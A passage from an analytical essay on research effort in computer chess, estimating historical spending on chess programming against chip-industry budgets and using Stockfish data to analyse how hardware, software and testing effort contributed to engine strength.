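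The purchase went badly. By 1992 Hegener & Glaser owed 28 million Deutschmarks, and in January 1993 it applied for a settlement that would pay its creditors 38 percent of the debt. Saitek bought the company in 1994 for about seven million. Ketterling (1993), in *Nürnberger Spielwarenmesse 1993 (Teil 2)*, attributed the trouble mainly to Fidelity and partly to a display-systems division that tied up a lot of cash. Little of the 28 million can therefore have gone into chess programming.

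Programs for personal computers then took over much of the market, and ChessBase, a German company, became one of the main sellers. A software publisher doesn't have to pay for a board, case or processor, so more of each sale can go to the programmer. That might have kept spending on programmers steady even as total revenue fell. This is speculation, because sales figures for ChessBase are missing, as they are for Novag.

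### Why large sales supported few programmers

Nelson wrote all of Fidelity's chess programs until Dan and Kathleen Spracklen joined at the start of the 1980s. If all three worked full-time and each cost $150,000 a year in 2020 dollars, their combined cost was about 0.4 percent of Fidelity's 1980 revenue. In 1988 Fidelity had 174 employees in Miami, so three programmers would have been less than two percent of those employees.

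The other manufacturers also depended on individuals. Mephisto's first program came from two students in Munich, Elmar Henne and Thomas Nitsche, one of whom had answered a two-line classified advertisement, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mephisto (H)*. After their program shared the microcomputer world title in 1984, Mephisto's manufacturer, Hegener & Glaser, replaced them with Richard Lang, and it later used several other outside authors. Julio Kaplan developed Saitek's machines, and Dave Kittinger was Novag's programmer throughout the 1980s. The industry sold millions of machines, and perhaps a dozen people wrote nearly all the programs for them.

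This was partly ordinary business sense. Most of the price of a chess computer went on components, assembly, shipping and the shop's margin. A finished program cost almost nothing to copy, so one good program was enough whether a manufacturer sold 10,000 machines or 600,000. The programs were also small, which left little work to divide among a team. Those in Mephisto's cheaper models of 1990 took up between 16 and 64 kilobytes, including a library of opening moves.

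Even so, Fidelity could have afforded thirty programmers in 1980 for about four percent of its revenue. Whether that would have paid depended on how many more machines it could sell by making them stronger, and the answer seems to have been very few. When prices fell to about $100 in 1979, the new models, including the hugely successful Chess Challenger 7, came with "no real strength improvement", according to a history on schaakcomputers.nl. Saitek led the world in sales in 1990 while its best machine ranked only 15th on the Swedish rating list. It advertised with the name of the reigning world champion, who had nothing to do with the programming. (The manual for one of Mephisto's top models mentioned Lang's name on page 11, in a copyright notice.)

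Buyers could hardly judge how strong a chess computer was. Perkins (2001), in *Pity the Poor Chess Computer Buyer*, recalled that when the first machines came out, people assumed they would be either unbeatable or too weak to be worth playing. By the end of the 1980s, even an old model could beat most customers. Ketterling thought that the cheaper and mid-priced machines did not need to be any stronger. Samole, who put his own rating at about 1,200, sometimes wondered what all the development was for.

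He was even less interested in the strongest programs. When Grottling asked whether Fidelity might buy the program of ChipTest, Deep Thought's predecessor, and sell it in a Fidelity case, Samole answered that such a machine would cost $5,000 to $10,000 and find 50 to 100 buyers, while he needed to sell at least 10,000 to start mass production. Fidelity had once released an Othello program that beat the world champion, and afterwards hardly anyone wanted it. He said Fidelity would have to close if a chess program ever became world champion.

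The incentive was stronger in Europe, where a championship title helped advertise expensive models. Samole admitted that losing the latest championship could hurt Fidelity's reputation there, although he said it meant nothing in America. But even Hegener & Glaser, which depended on winning, saw no reason to pay for two top programming teams. After it took over Fidelity, the Spracklens left for Saitek, and Manfred Hegener told Ketterling that he had wanted to avoid internal competition and duplication at the highest level of play.

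### An estimate for one year in each decade

Total spending has to be estimated from the cost of people and machines. The estimate below multiplies the number of full-time equivalents in each decade by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, the assumed cost of employing a programmer at 2020 prices, including overheads. It applies the same rate to volunteers and students, so it measures what the work would have cost an employer, which is more than anyone paid.

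The Cray calculation gives a machine cost of about $600 an hour in 2020 dollars, and the estimate uses this rate for every large computer. Running a program on one for 50 to 300 hours a year would have cost $30,000 to $180,000. Belle's parts cost around $50,000 in 2020 dollars, which is within that range. For a program on a microcomputer, the estimate is $3,000 to $10,000 a year.

In the 1985 estimate, 16 to 100 full-time equivalents cost $1.6 million to $20 million. If a quarter of the 24 to 100 active programs ran on large computers and the rest on microcomputers, machines add $0.2 million to $5 million, for a total of $1.8 million to $25 million. The other rows use the same method, but assume that all programs ran on large computers in 1965 and 1975, a tenth did in 1995 and none did in 2005.

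For comparison, the chipmaker Intel spent roughly $15 million on research and development in 1975, $195 million in 1985, $1.3 billion in 1995 and $5.1 billion in 2005. The last two columns use these amounts adjusted to 2020 prices.

| Year | People | Machines | Total for chess | Intel's research budget | Chess as a share of Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.1–1.6 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–2.5 | not yet founded | – |
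| 1975 | 0.6–8 | 0.4–7 | 1–15 | 70 | 1–21% |
| 1985 | 1.6–20 | 0.2–5 | 1.8–25 | 470 | 0.4–5% |
| 1995 | 1.7–22 | 0.2–4 | 1.9–26 | 2,200 | 0.1–1.2% |
| 2005 | 0.7–30 | 0.1–2 | 0.8–32 | 6,800 | 0.01–0.5% |

*Amounts are in millions of 2020 dollars. The row for 1995 leaves out IBM's work on Deep Blue.*

The ranges are wide because the low end combines the most pessimistic assumptions and the high end the most generous, so the true figures are probably well inside them. The ranges also have every weakness of the headcounts, so the table isn't independent evidence that the number of people grew and then levelled off.

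The table compares computer chess with a field where spending surged. Between 1975 and 1995, the low and high estimates of chess spending both slightly less than doubled, while Intel's budget grew about thirtyfold after inflation. Chess spending rose more slowly than the number of people working on it because more of them used cheap microcomputers. Intel's growth was exceptional, but the difference is so large that choosing another company would hardly change the conclusion.

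### How far the missing records could change the answer

Spending on computer chess was small on any reasonable reading. Actual spending in 1995 would have to be more than eight times the top of the range to match even a tenth of Intel's budget. An overlooked grant would not be enough to make up that difference. HiTech's DARPA contract might add about a million dollars a year if all of it went to chess, and the high estimate for the 1980s already allows for that.

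A more serious omission from the headcounts is the manufacturers' engineers, who made the expensive models stronger by fitting faster processors. If each of the five leading manufacturers employed ten to twenty such engineers in 1985, they would add $5 million to $20 million, which would more than triple the low estimate and could nearly double the high one. Even then, computer chess would have cost less than a tenth of Intel's research budget that year.

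The omission of manufacturers' engineers matters more for the claim that spending was constant. In the table, spending grows about tenfold between 1965 and 1985 and then shows no clear trend. If the engineers belong in the count, spending rose more steeply around 1980 and should have fallen in the early 1990s, as chess computers lost their market and Fidelity closed. Spending would then have peaked in the middle of the record, while engines on the SSDF list kept gaining about fifty points a year. Staff lists from two or three of the manufacturers would help show whether this peak was real.

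Records of what the leading programmers earned would be of limited use in measuring effort. A royalty of one dollar on each of 600,000 machines would have made a programmer rich, but it would have paid for more hours of programming only if the programmer used it to hire someone. For the years after 1990, the accounts of ChessBase and its competitors would be more informative, especially if they showed how many people the companies paid to improve their engines.

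## Computing power, the input that did grow

Computing power kept growing even in the decades when the number of chess programmers and their budgets did not. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, calculated that the computing power behind leading chess programs grew by 38 percent a year between 1957 and 2019. At that rate it doubles about every two years, and over the period it grew roughly a hundred-million-fold. The total input to chess programs therefore kept growing after 1985, even if the workforce was flat.

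Chipmakers paid for most of this growth. They developed faster processors for other customers, and chess programmers benefited by buying ordinary new computers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky remarks that the efforts of chess-program enthusiasts are "small compared to the vast effort Intel puts into creating better computer chips". The spending estimates for 1985 and later support this.

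He also argues that where computers are visibly getting better at something, today's algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on today's computer. He says this is definitely true of chess. If he is right, the equivalent of a few dozen full-time programmers improved computer chess at least as much as the entire chip industry did.

A faster computer makes an engine stronger mainly by letting it look further ahead. If each side had ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead would require examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would require a million. Real programs skip many useless lines, and Grace uses a rule from Levy and Newborn that a sixfold increase in speed adds one move of depth. The builders of the strongest machines relied heavily on speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that Northwestern's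 Chess 4.5 showed in the late 1970s that emphasizing hardware speed might work better than imitating human thought. Belle, Cray Blitz, HiTech and then Hsu's own machines followed the same approach until the mid-1990s.

Faster computers also speed up the research itself. Suppose a programmer wants to test whether a change has made an engine ten points stronger. If it has, the engine should score 51.4 percent against its old version. If two games in five are draws, distinguishing that score reliably from 50 percent takes about 3,000 games, or three weeks on one computer at ten minutes a game. After ten years of growth at 38 percent a year, a new computer could play games of the same quality 25 times as fast and finish in less than a day. In this respect, research effort grew even where the number of programmers stayed the same.

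### What a doubling of speed is worth

The oldest measurement comes from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Each extra level was worth about 200 Elo points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. By the sixfold rule, 200 points a level is about 77 points for each doubling of speed. The Deep Blue team planned its hardware using a slightly lower figure of 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, or 60 for each doubling.

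In 2008 the organisers of the Swedish list changed their test computers, and the average engine gained 120 points. The new machines had processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace used another rating list to estimate that the operating system was worth about 30 points and that each doubling of the number of processors was worth 30 to 60, which leaves at most 30 points for the doubled processor speed. She also cites a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. Extra processors help less because they can't divide a search perfectly between them.

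Thompson and his colleagues at MIT and the University of Brasília instead used historical ratings and search speeds for 31 programs. The ratings came from results against humans up to 2006 and from world computer championships afterwards. They fitted a straight line to the data and found that a tenfold increase in positions searched per second was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. The figure for Go was almost the same, at 246 points for a tenfold increase.

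A single engine gains less and less from each doubling of computing power. Hippke, who published his tests on the forum LessWrong, played the 2016 engine Stockfish 8 against itself, giving one side half the thinking time. He repeated this with shorter and shorter times to get ratings for speeds down to those of very old computers. Both players were Stockfish 8, though people sometimes describe these as matches against old engines. At the slowest speeds, a doubling was worth about 300 rating points. The gain fell to around 70 points in a middle range and only 30 after about ten doublings.

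In the top match of the ladder in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), halving the thinking time lowered the rating by just 14 points. The match had only 100 games, so the true figure could easily be thirty points higher or lower. Matches between versions of one engine also tend to exaggerate differences, so the ladder and the Belle experiment may both overstate the gains from computing power. Stockfish's developers measured a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 by playing versions against each other, while a list that tests many engines together put it at 379.

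One cause of the decline at the top is that strong engines draw most of their games. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw with good enough play and guesses, without offering a measurement, that no player will ever get past about 4,000. This effect matters little for the climb through the human range, because the best engines were still below 3,000 when they completed it, but it is a reason to distrust gains per doubling from recent engines as evidence about the 1980s.

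Hippke also tested an old engine, Rebel 6, on a modern computer. The Rebel series was among the strongest from 1980 to 2005, and Rebel 6 had a rating of 2,415 on a Pentium 90, a personal computer of 1994. Hippke gave it about 200 times as much computing and ran 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results he estimated the gap at 941 points, give or take 63, and Rebel's new rating at 2,689. The extra computing had added 274 points, or 36 per doubling.

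With these figures one can estimate what a much larger hardware budget would have bought. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings.

| Basis of the estimate | Points per doubling | Points for a thousandfold increase | Years of progress at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle against itself, rated 1,400–2,000 | 77 | 770 | 15 |
| Leading programs, 1957–2019 | 73 | 730 | 15 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | 60 | 600 | 12 |
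| Rule of thumb for more processors | 40 | 400 | 8 |
| Rebel 6 on a modern computer | 36 | 360 | 7 |
| Stockfish 8, upper part of its ladder | 30 | 300 | 6 |

If a sponsor in 1985 had raised a team's hardware budget from $5,000 a year to $5 million, the team could have bought more of that year's processors, but not the next decade's. The row for 40 points a doubling is therefore probably the most realistic, and it puts the team about eight years ahead of the trend. The chip industry took about twenty years to deliver the same thousandfold increase to everyone. The sponsor's money would have bought less than twenty years of chess progress because software also improved during those years.

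The gain also comes only once. To pull further ahead of the trend each year, the sponsor would have to keep multiplying the budget. Doubling it every year would add about 40 points a year to the usual 50, and after ten years the budget would be a thousand times larger. A surge in hardware spending could therefore have nearly doubled the pace of progress in computer chess for a decade, but that progress would still have been steady.

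### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of the progress, which is the most cautious of the published estimates, and she calls the evidence very noisy. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Computing power grew 38 percent a year, a little under half a doubling. At 60 rating points per doubling, that accounts for 28 of the 50 points gained each year.

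Grace argues against an older view that hardware accounted for nearly all the progress in computer chess. Levy and Newborn had noticed that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each extra level of search that hardware made possible. That would mean better software added nothing, which Grace finds implausible. She points to the engine Rybka, whose version 1.1 led the field in 2006 but was about 200 points weaker than version 4.1 on equal hardware.

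Thompson and colleagues seem to side with Levy and Newborn. In their data, differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings. The corresponding figures for four other fields are 49 percent for Go, 85 percent for oil drilling at BP, 87 percent for predicting the shapes of proteins (based on only five programs) and between 73 and 94 percent for weather forecasts. Readers could easily take the chess result to mean that programmers were responsible for just 12 percent of the progress.

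The rise in chess ratings can't all be attributed to computing power. Both rose steadily for sixty years, but so did programmers' knowledge of how to write a chess engine. When a regression includes only computing, its estimate of computing's effect also includes the effect of anything else that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing together with the changes to algorithms needed to use it. They also assume that the amount of labour hardly changed, citing the US weather agency, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. But the number of people working on chess grew several times over before 1985, and the regression would count their contribution as computing.

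Another problem with their measure of computing power, positions searched per second, is that it depends on the program as well as the chip. A programmer who rewrites an engine to run twice as fast doubles its measured computing power on the same hardware.

The paper's claim that more computing causes better play has stronger support. It is based on experiments by engineers, who can run the same program for longer, and on owners' willingness to pay for ever more expensive machines. The paper acknowledges that the argument from spending is weaker for chess since 1997, because the cost of the computers that chess programs used peaked with Deep Blue and has fallen since.

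Running old and new engines on both old and new computers separates the two causes more directly. This requires four ratings, and Hippke's results supply three. The fourth, for a modern engine on a Pentium 90, has to be estimated from his ratings for Stockfish 8 on other machines. Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a 486 from 1994, which is slightly slower than the Pentium, and about 3,000 on a PC from 1997, so a reasonable guess for the Pentium is 2,900.

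| | Pentium 90 (1994) | PC of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,900 | 3,630 |

The gain from the top left to the bottom right is 1,215 points. Replacing the computer first attributes 274 points, or 23 percent, to hardware, which is the split Hippke reports. Replacing the engine first attributes about 485 points to software and 730 to the new computer, so hardware's share is 60 percent. The shares differ because each improvement adds more when the other is already in place, and neither order is more correct. Yudkowsky also writes that extra hardware raises the returns to better algorithms. Grace's figure of one half falls between the two shares.

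The ratings in the table are only roughly comparable, because they come from different lists and the Stockfish row combines version 8 with version 13. Part of version 13's strength comes from a neural network that scores positions, which its developers trained on a large number of examples. Some of the improvement counted here as software therefore depended on computing power used during development.

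Comparing the other two corners of the same table tests Yudkowsky's claim. The new engine on the old computer has about 2,900 points, some 200 more than the old engine on the new computer, which has 2,689. That comparison spans 26 years. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 spans eight, much closer to Yudkowsky's ten. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, while affordable processors became only about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021. Stockfish 13 on the older machine would therefore have comfortably beaten Stockfish 3 on the newer one. Hippke ran these matches at very fast time settings, but the margin is wide. Yudkowsky appears to be right about chess since the 1990s. Nobody seems to have run the same test for the 1970s and 1980s, when builders of special hardware led the field.

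### Winning in 1995 or matching today's engines

Better software might beat better hardware in a match and still save less money. The difference between winning matches and saving money became clear when Christiano tried to find out how easy it is to improve software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered up to $10,000 for a careful set of matches between old and new engines. Hippke had already done part of the work and did more in response.

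In a later online discussion of Hippke's graphs, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8. He avoided later versions to leave out the computing used to train their neural networks. By his reading, someone with modern software could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, and someone with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less on computing. Measured this way, hardware progress was several times more important than software progress.

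The figure of 50 may be too high. On slow machines, Stockfish 8 loses between 120 and 250 points each time its computing power is halved, so its lead of about 485 points over Rebel on the Pentium would disappear after about three halvings, a roughly eightfold saving in computing power. Christiano used a different engine and different graphs, and a discrepancy this large shows how uncertain such estimates are. Still, a smaller saving would strengthen his point about 1995.

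Software matters far more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015. Christiano notes that one basically can't scale the old algorithms up that far. Rebel, for example, gained 36 points per doubling over its first 200-fold increase in computing. At that rate it would need another 26 doublings, or about seventy million times more computing, to match Stockfish 13, and each further doubling would probably add less.

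Both comparisons bear on the objection about research effort. Christiano was interested in what a project with a large software lead could do. A team that somehow had twenty years of extra chess progress in 1995 could have competed with a fiftieth of the leader's computing power. That is a substantial advantage, but not an overwhelming one against rivals with bigger machines. With equal machines, the team would have beaten everyone easily.

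Christiano adds that hardware came out ahead "despite much faster scale-up of investment in software". If that is true, it seriously weakens the objection, because chess would then be a field where software effort grew quickly and contributed relatively little. But he gives no figures, and he probably had no estimate of total investment in chess engines, since his prize post had offered money for any convincing one. His claim has little support for the two decades before Rybka passed Kasparov's rating. The estimates for 1995 and 2005 show no clear growth in spending on chess, while Intel's budget tripled. Investment may have risen quickly after 2005, as volunteers gathered around Stockfish.

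### Software that improves because computers do

A new engine can be better than an old one in two ways. It may play better on any computer, or it may use methods that suit the faster computers of its own time but would have been useless or even harmful on a slow one. Christiano designed his experiment to separate these. One match measures how little computing the new engine needs to equal the old engine on its original hardware. The other measures how much more computing the old engine needs to equal the new one at modern speeds. Each match gives a ratio of the old engine's computing to the new engine's, and any excess in the second ratio over the first reflects adaptation to faster computers.

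The available results suggest that adaptation was important. At 1995 speeds, new software reduced the computation needed by a factor of between eight and fifty. At modern speeds, Hippke found that Stockfish 13 could equal Rebel 6 while examining 20,000 positions a move to Rebel's 16 million, an 800-fold reduction. Even using the higher figure for 1995, the new software was worth fewer than six doublings of computing power at the old speeds and nearly ten at the new ones. The exact proportions mean little, because the comparison mixes different engines and some programs do more work per position than others.

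There are good reasons to expect this pattern. Programmers write for the computers they own. A refinement that takes extra time to judge each position may make a slow engine search one level less deeply, which hurts its play more than the refinement helps, but a fast engine loses little. Rules for deciding which lines to skip matter more as the search gets deeper, because there are more lines to skip. Faster computers also let programmers find small improvements by running thousands of test games. This fits Hanson's suspicion that programmers are short of computing power rather than ideas.

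Researchers have found something similar in machine learning. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing it then needed. The innovations they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

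Most of the remainder came from changes whose value grows with scale. The largest was the move around 2017 from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The trend implies a ratio of around 350 at the computing budgets of 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at that scale and attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more data.

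These estimates depend on a long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by 2023 standards, and the authors acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. A small error in the slope makes a large difference to the extrapolated estimates, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the authors raised or lowered the difference in slopes by a quarter.

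Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms may appear to progress steadily more because computing power grows steadily than because discoveries arrive at a steady rate. The same could be true of chess. In the objection, the smooth rise in ratings comes from a steady number of programmers, but chips also improved smoothly. If much of the software progress came from making good use of each new generation of chips, better chips would have made the rise smooth both directly and through the software. Additional programmers would then have made less difference than the objection implies.

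Programmers would probably still have made some progress without faster computers. Stockfish 8 plays at Kasparov's level on a 486 from 1994, but no engine on ordinary hardware reached that level on the Swedish list until 2006. So better software could have gained several hundred rating points on the computers of 1994. It is harder to say whether more programmers could have found those improvements at the time, because Stockfish's developers found many of them by playing enormous numbers of test games on computers that nobody had in 1994.

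## What statistical estimates say extra effort buys

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how much faster a technology improves when more people work on it. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied it to computer chips, crop yields and medicine. Computer chess is one of the few kinds of software with enough data to estimate the equation in any detail.

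### The law of motion

For chess, the equation describes software efficiency, meaning how little computing an engine needs to reach a given strength. Call this A. When A doubles, an engine plays equally well with half the computing. If I is the research effort at a given time, the law of motion is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes no more work than the first. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, unless effort increases. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41 percent, because some researchers try the same ideas or get in each other's way.

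If effort grows by the same percentage every year, efficiency settles at a growth rate where the speedup from extra effort offsets the slowdown from growing difficulty. That rate is λ/β times the growth rate of effort. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 2, effort that grows by 5 percent a year sustains efficiency growth of 10 percent a year.

If effort is constant instead, the equation has a simple solution. Starting from a growth rate g, the rate after t years is

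g / (1 + β × g × t)

Unless β is zero, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls every year, so it can't keep growing exponentially. With β = 0.5 and a starting rate of 0.3 a year, the growth rate halves in about seven years and falls to a third of its starting value in about thirteen.

Exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line in chess ratings. If the number of programmers stayed constant while improvements became harder to find, the line would gradually flatten.

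The law also resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to model chess strength by the cumulative time engineers have spent. When λ is 1, efficiency depends only on the total effort so far, however it was spread over the years. With a lower λ, many people working for a short time achieve less than a few people working the same total hours over a longer time.

### Fitting the law to Stockfish

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted the law to the open-source engine Stockfish, using data from about 2012 onwards. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. On the advice of a major contributor, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day. They had this figure for every day, along with 255 measurements of the engine's strength.

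They converted ratings into efficiency using the Stockfish project's own figures for how many rating points extra speed adds. Doubling the speed adds 99 points by those figures, so a version that gained 99 points counts as twice as efficient.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ, the effect of current effort | 0.392 | 0.079 |
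| r = λ/β, the long-run return | 0.825 | 0.15 |

So improvements to Stockfish got harder to find, and more testing sped up progress. If testing had no effect, chance would produce evidence this strong about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with testing effort as under one without it. This gives the law some support, though Erdil and colleagues describe the advantage as slight.

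Even this much is unusual. When they fitted the same law to the productivity of the US economy since 1948, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. Stockfish's testing effort rose and fell more independently of its efficiency, which makes the two exponents easier to estimate separately.

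The estimate of λ implies that a tenfold rise in effort makes progress about 2.5 times (10^0.392) as fast, with a range of 1.7 to 3.5 at two standard errors either way. The gain in speed then fades, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. If effort stayed at ten times its old level, the engine would eventually approach 6.7 times (10^0.825) the efficiency it would otherwise have had, a lead of about 270 points on Stockfish's scale. The lead would grow further only if effort kept rising.

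We can use the estimate of β to calculate what a constant workforce should have produced. If software contributed 25 of the 50 points that engines gained each year in 1985, and each doubling of computing added 60 points, then software efficiency was growing at a rate of 0.29 a year. With constant effort and Stockfish's β, the pace would have changed as follows.

| Years of constant effort | Points a year from software | Total software gain | Total at an unchanged pace |
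|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 95 | 125 |
| 10 | 11 | 157 | 250 |
| 15 | 8 | 204 | 375 |
| 20 | 7 | 240 | 500 |

With Stockfish's own figure of 99 points per doubling, software would have been adding nine points a year by the end instead of seven. Either way, software progress would have slowed by more than 60 percent in twenty years. If hardware had kept adding 25 points a year, total progress would have fallen from 50 points a year to about 33. The Swedish ratings seem to have stayed much closer to a straight line.

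### Why dividing growth rates gives 2.4

A quicker way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, which gives an r of about 2.4. This is nearly three times the full model's estimate of 0.825. The difference matters because some forecasts about AI depend on whether r is above or below 1.

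Division works once a project has reached a steady state in which growth in effort just offsets growing difficulty. Erdil and colleagues show that it can also work without exponential growth if effort rises steadily and λ is large, but λ is small for Stockfish. Under the fitted law, 23 percent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. Most of the observed 55 percent would then be temporary, because a young project made its easier improvements first.

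The same shortcut could give a misleading answer for the decades before Stockfish, for which rough growth rates are nearly all that anyone has. If the number of programmers hardly grew after 1985, dividing by that near-zero growth would give an absurdly large r, which would mean attributing all the progress to a tiny growth in effort.

### Reasons to doubt the Stockfish figures

In 2020 Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions, and its efficiency jumped. In many statistical models, progress consists of small random steps, so Erdil and colleagues used one that allows occasional large gains. Even so, jumps of this size were uncommon when they simulated the fitted model. They also split their data so that the jump fell in the part used for fitting. If it had fallen in the later part, the comparison would mostly have tested how well each version allowed for such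 jumps.

The jump is hard to explain by Stockfish's own effort. Neural networks came from the much larger field of machine learning, and counting chess tests leaves out the work done there. Erdil and colleagues mention this kind of spillover as a general problem for measuring effort. In the fitted model, what looks like the largest single improvement of the decade counts mainly as good luck.

They also warn that effort may respond to how promising the work looks. If developers propose more changes when they expect easy gains, testing and progress will rise together even if the extra tests contribute little, and the estimate of λ will be too high. It could also be too low, if developers test more when progress stalls. Economists usually address this problem by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort, such as a large donor withdrawing its computers for reasons unrelated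 to chess. Erdil and colleagues looked for something like this but found nothing suitable, and they think a better analysis could overturn their finding that effort matters.

The figure of 99 points per doubling also affects r. If a doubling were worth 70 points, the same rating gains would represent 1.4 times as many doublings of efficiency, and r would rise from 0.83 to 1.17. β would fall in proportion, and λ would stay the same. Since an engine gains less from each doubling as it gets stronger, a fixed figure probably understates the later efficiency gains, so part of the apparent slowdown in ideas might come from the rating scale. The 2.5-fold effect of a tenfold rise in effort doesn't depend on this figure, so it is safer to quote than r.

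### The dilemma in a steady record

Thompson and colleagues estimate that leading chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019, which is lower than Grace's fifty but covers a longer period. If ratings rose steadily over that period, and software contributed a steady share of the gain, the law of motion leads to a dilemma.

If effort was flat, as the objection says, then steady growth in efficiency requires β to be close to zero, which means that improvements were not getting harder to find. Extra programmers would then have made progress permanently faster. With Stockfish's λ, a workforce that doubled every two years for twenty years would have been making progress 15 times as fast by the end. The chess record would have curved sharply upwards, and the objector would be right that the straight line reflects a lack of investment.

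If improvements got harder, as they did for Stockfish, effort would have had to grow by about 42 percent a year, or double every two years, for software to keep adding 25 points a year. The claim that effort was constant would then be badly wrong.

The number of programmers fits neither case well. If we assume it grew tenfold between the 1960s and the 1980s and set β to zero, software progress should have sped up from 25 points a year to about 60. Even the rough early ratings should show a change that large, and they don't. After 1985 the number stayed roughly level, so with Stockfish's β, progress should have slowed as in the table above, but it apparently didn't.

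Computing power could explain this, because programmers used it to test their ideas as well as to play. If effort means the capacity to run test games, which is close to what Erdil and colleagues measured, it grew by 38 percent a year, nearly the rate the law requires. With r = 0.825, that growth would sustain software gains of about 23 points a year, close to the 25 that the record suggests. The close match is partly luck, since assuming a different number of points per doubling of computing power would change both figures. Still, improvements could have been getting harder to find all along without slowing the rise in ratings, because better computers made up for it.

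Programmers presumably mattered too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a version of the law in which effort combines research computing with human or artificial labour. If the two have equal weight and the number of programmers is constant, computing growth of 38 percent a year raises combined effort by only 17 percent a year. By the Stockfish estimates, this would sustain 11 or 12 points a year, about half the software progress. The result also depends on how easily computing can replace people. If a programmer with a thousand times more test games still has a limited number of ideas to test, a constant workforce eventually becomes a bottleneck.

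If growth in the computing used for tests explains the steady record, effort in the broad sense was not constant, which counts against the objection as it is usually stated. But an objector could reply that this growth came from the chip industry, without anyone investing more in chess. A field that also multiplied its researchers might move faster. How much faster depends on λ for people, but the Stockfish data measure only λ for tests.

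In this law, "harder to find" refers to proportional savings in computing, so β is zero when each halving of the required computing takes the same amount of work. If A were the Elo rating instead, steady gains of fifty points would be a falling percentage of a rising rating, and improvements would seem to be getting harder to find. Efficiency is the better choice because steady growth in effort can plausibly produce steady percentage growth in efficiency, which is the condition that Erdil and colleagues give for using the law. However, efficiency growth may have been less steady than growth in the ratings. If a doubling of computing added fewer points by the 1990s than in the 1970s, the same software gain in points would represent faster growth in efficiency.

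### From test games to the programmers of the 1970s

A team in the 1970s could not have tested small improvements the way Stockfish's developers do. With 300 hours of borrowed machine time a year, it could play 1,800 ten-minute games, and confirming a ten-point improvement takes about 3,000. But a 100-point improvement can be confirmed just as reliably with about thirty games, so programmers could recognise large gains, such as those from iterative deepening. They were probably held back more by a lack of time to think and write code than by being unable to measure small gains.

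This suggests that extra people might have helped more in the 1970s than extra tests did after 2012. Slate and Atkin, for example, could have given a third programmer some of the jobs they kept putting off. But more people might also have duplicated more work, as happened with alpha–beta pruning, and duplication lowers λ.

Tests may also have grown faster than the real effort behind Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could measure effort narrowly, by counting the people working on leading chess engines, or broadly, by counting everyone who works on game-playing programs. Narrow measures often grow faster because they start from a lower base. If real effort only tripled while tests rose tenfold, λ for real effort would be nearer 0.8, and a tenfold rise in that effort would make progress about six times as fast, instead of 2.5 times.

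It is even less clear whether β was the same. The law assumes a single β throughout, but improvements may have been easier to find when almost nobody had looked for them. A field could have a β near zero while basic methods are still missing and a higher one once engines are far stronger than any human. The law could then fit each period reasonably well when fitted separately, but predict one period poorly from the other.

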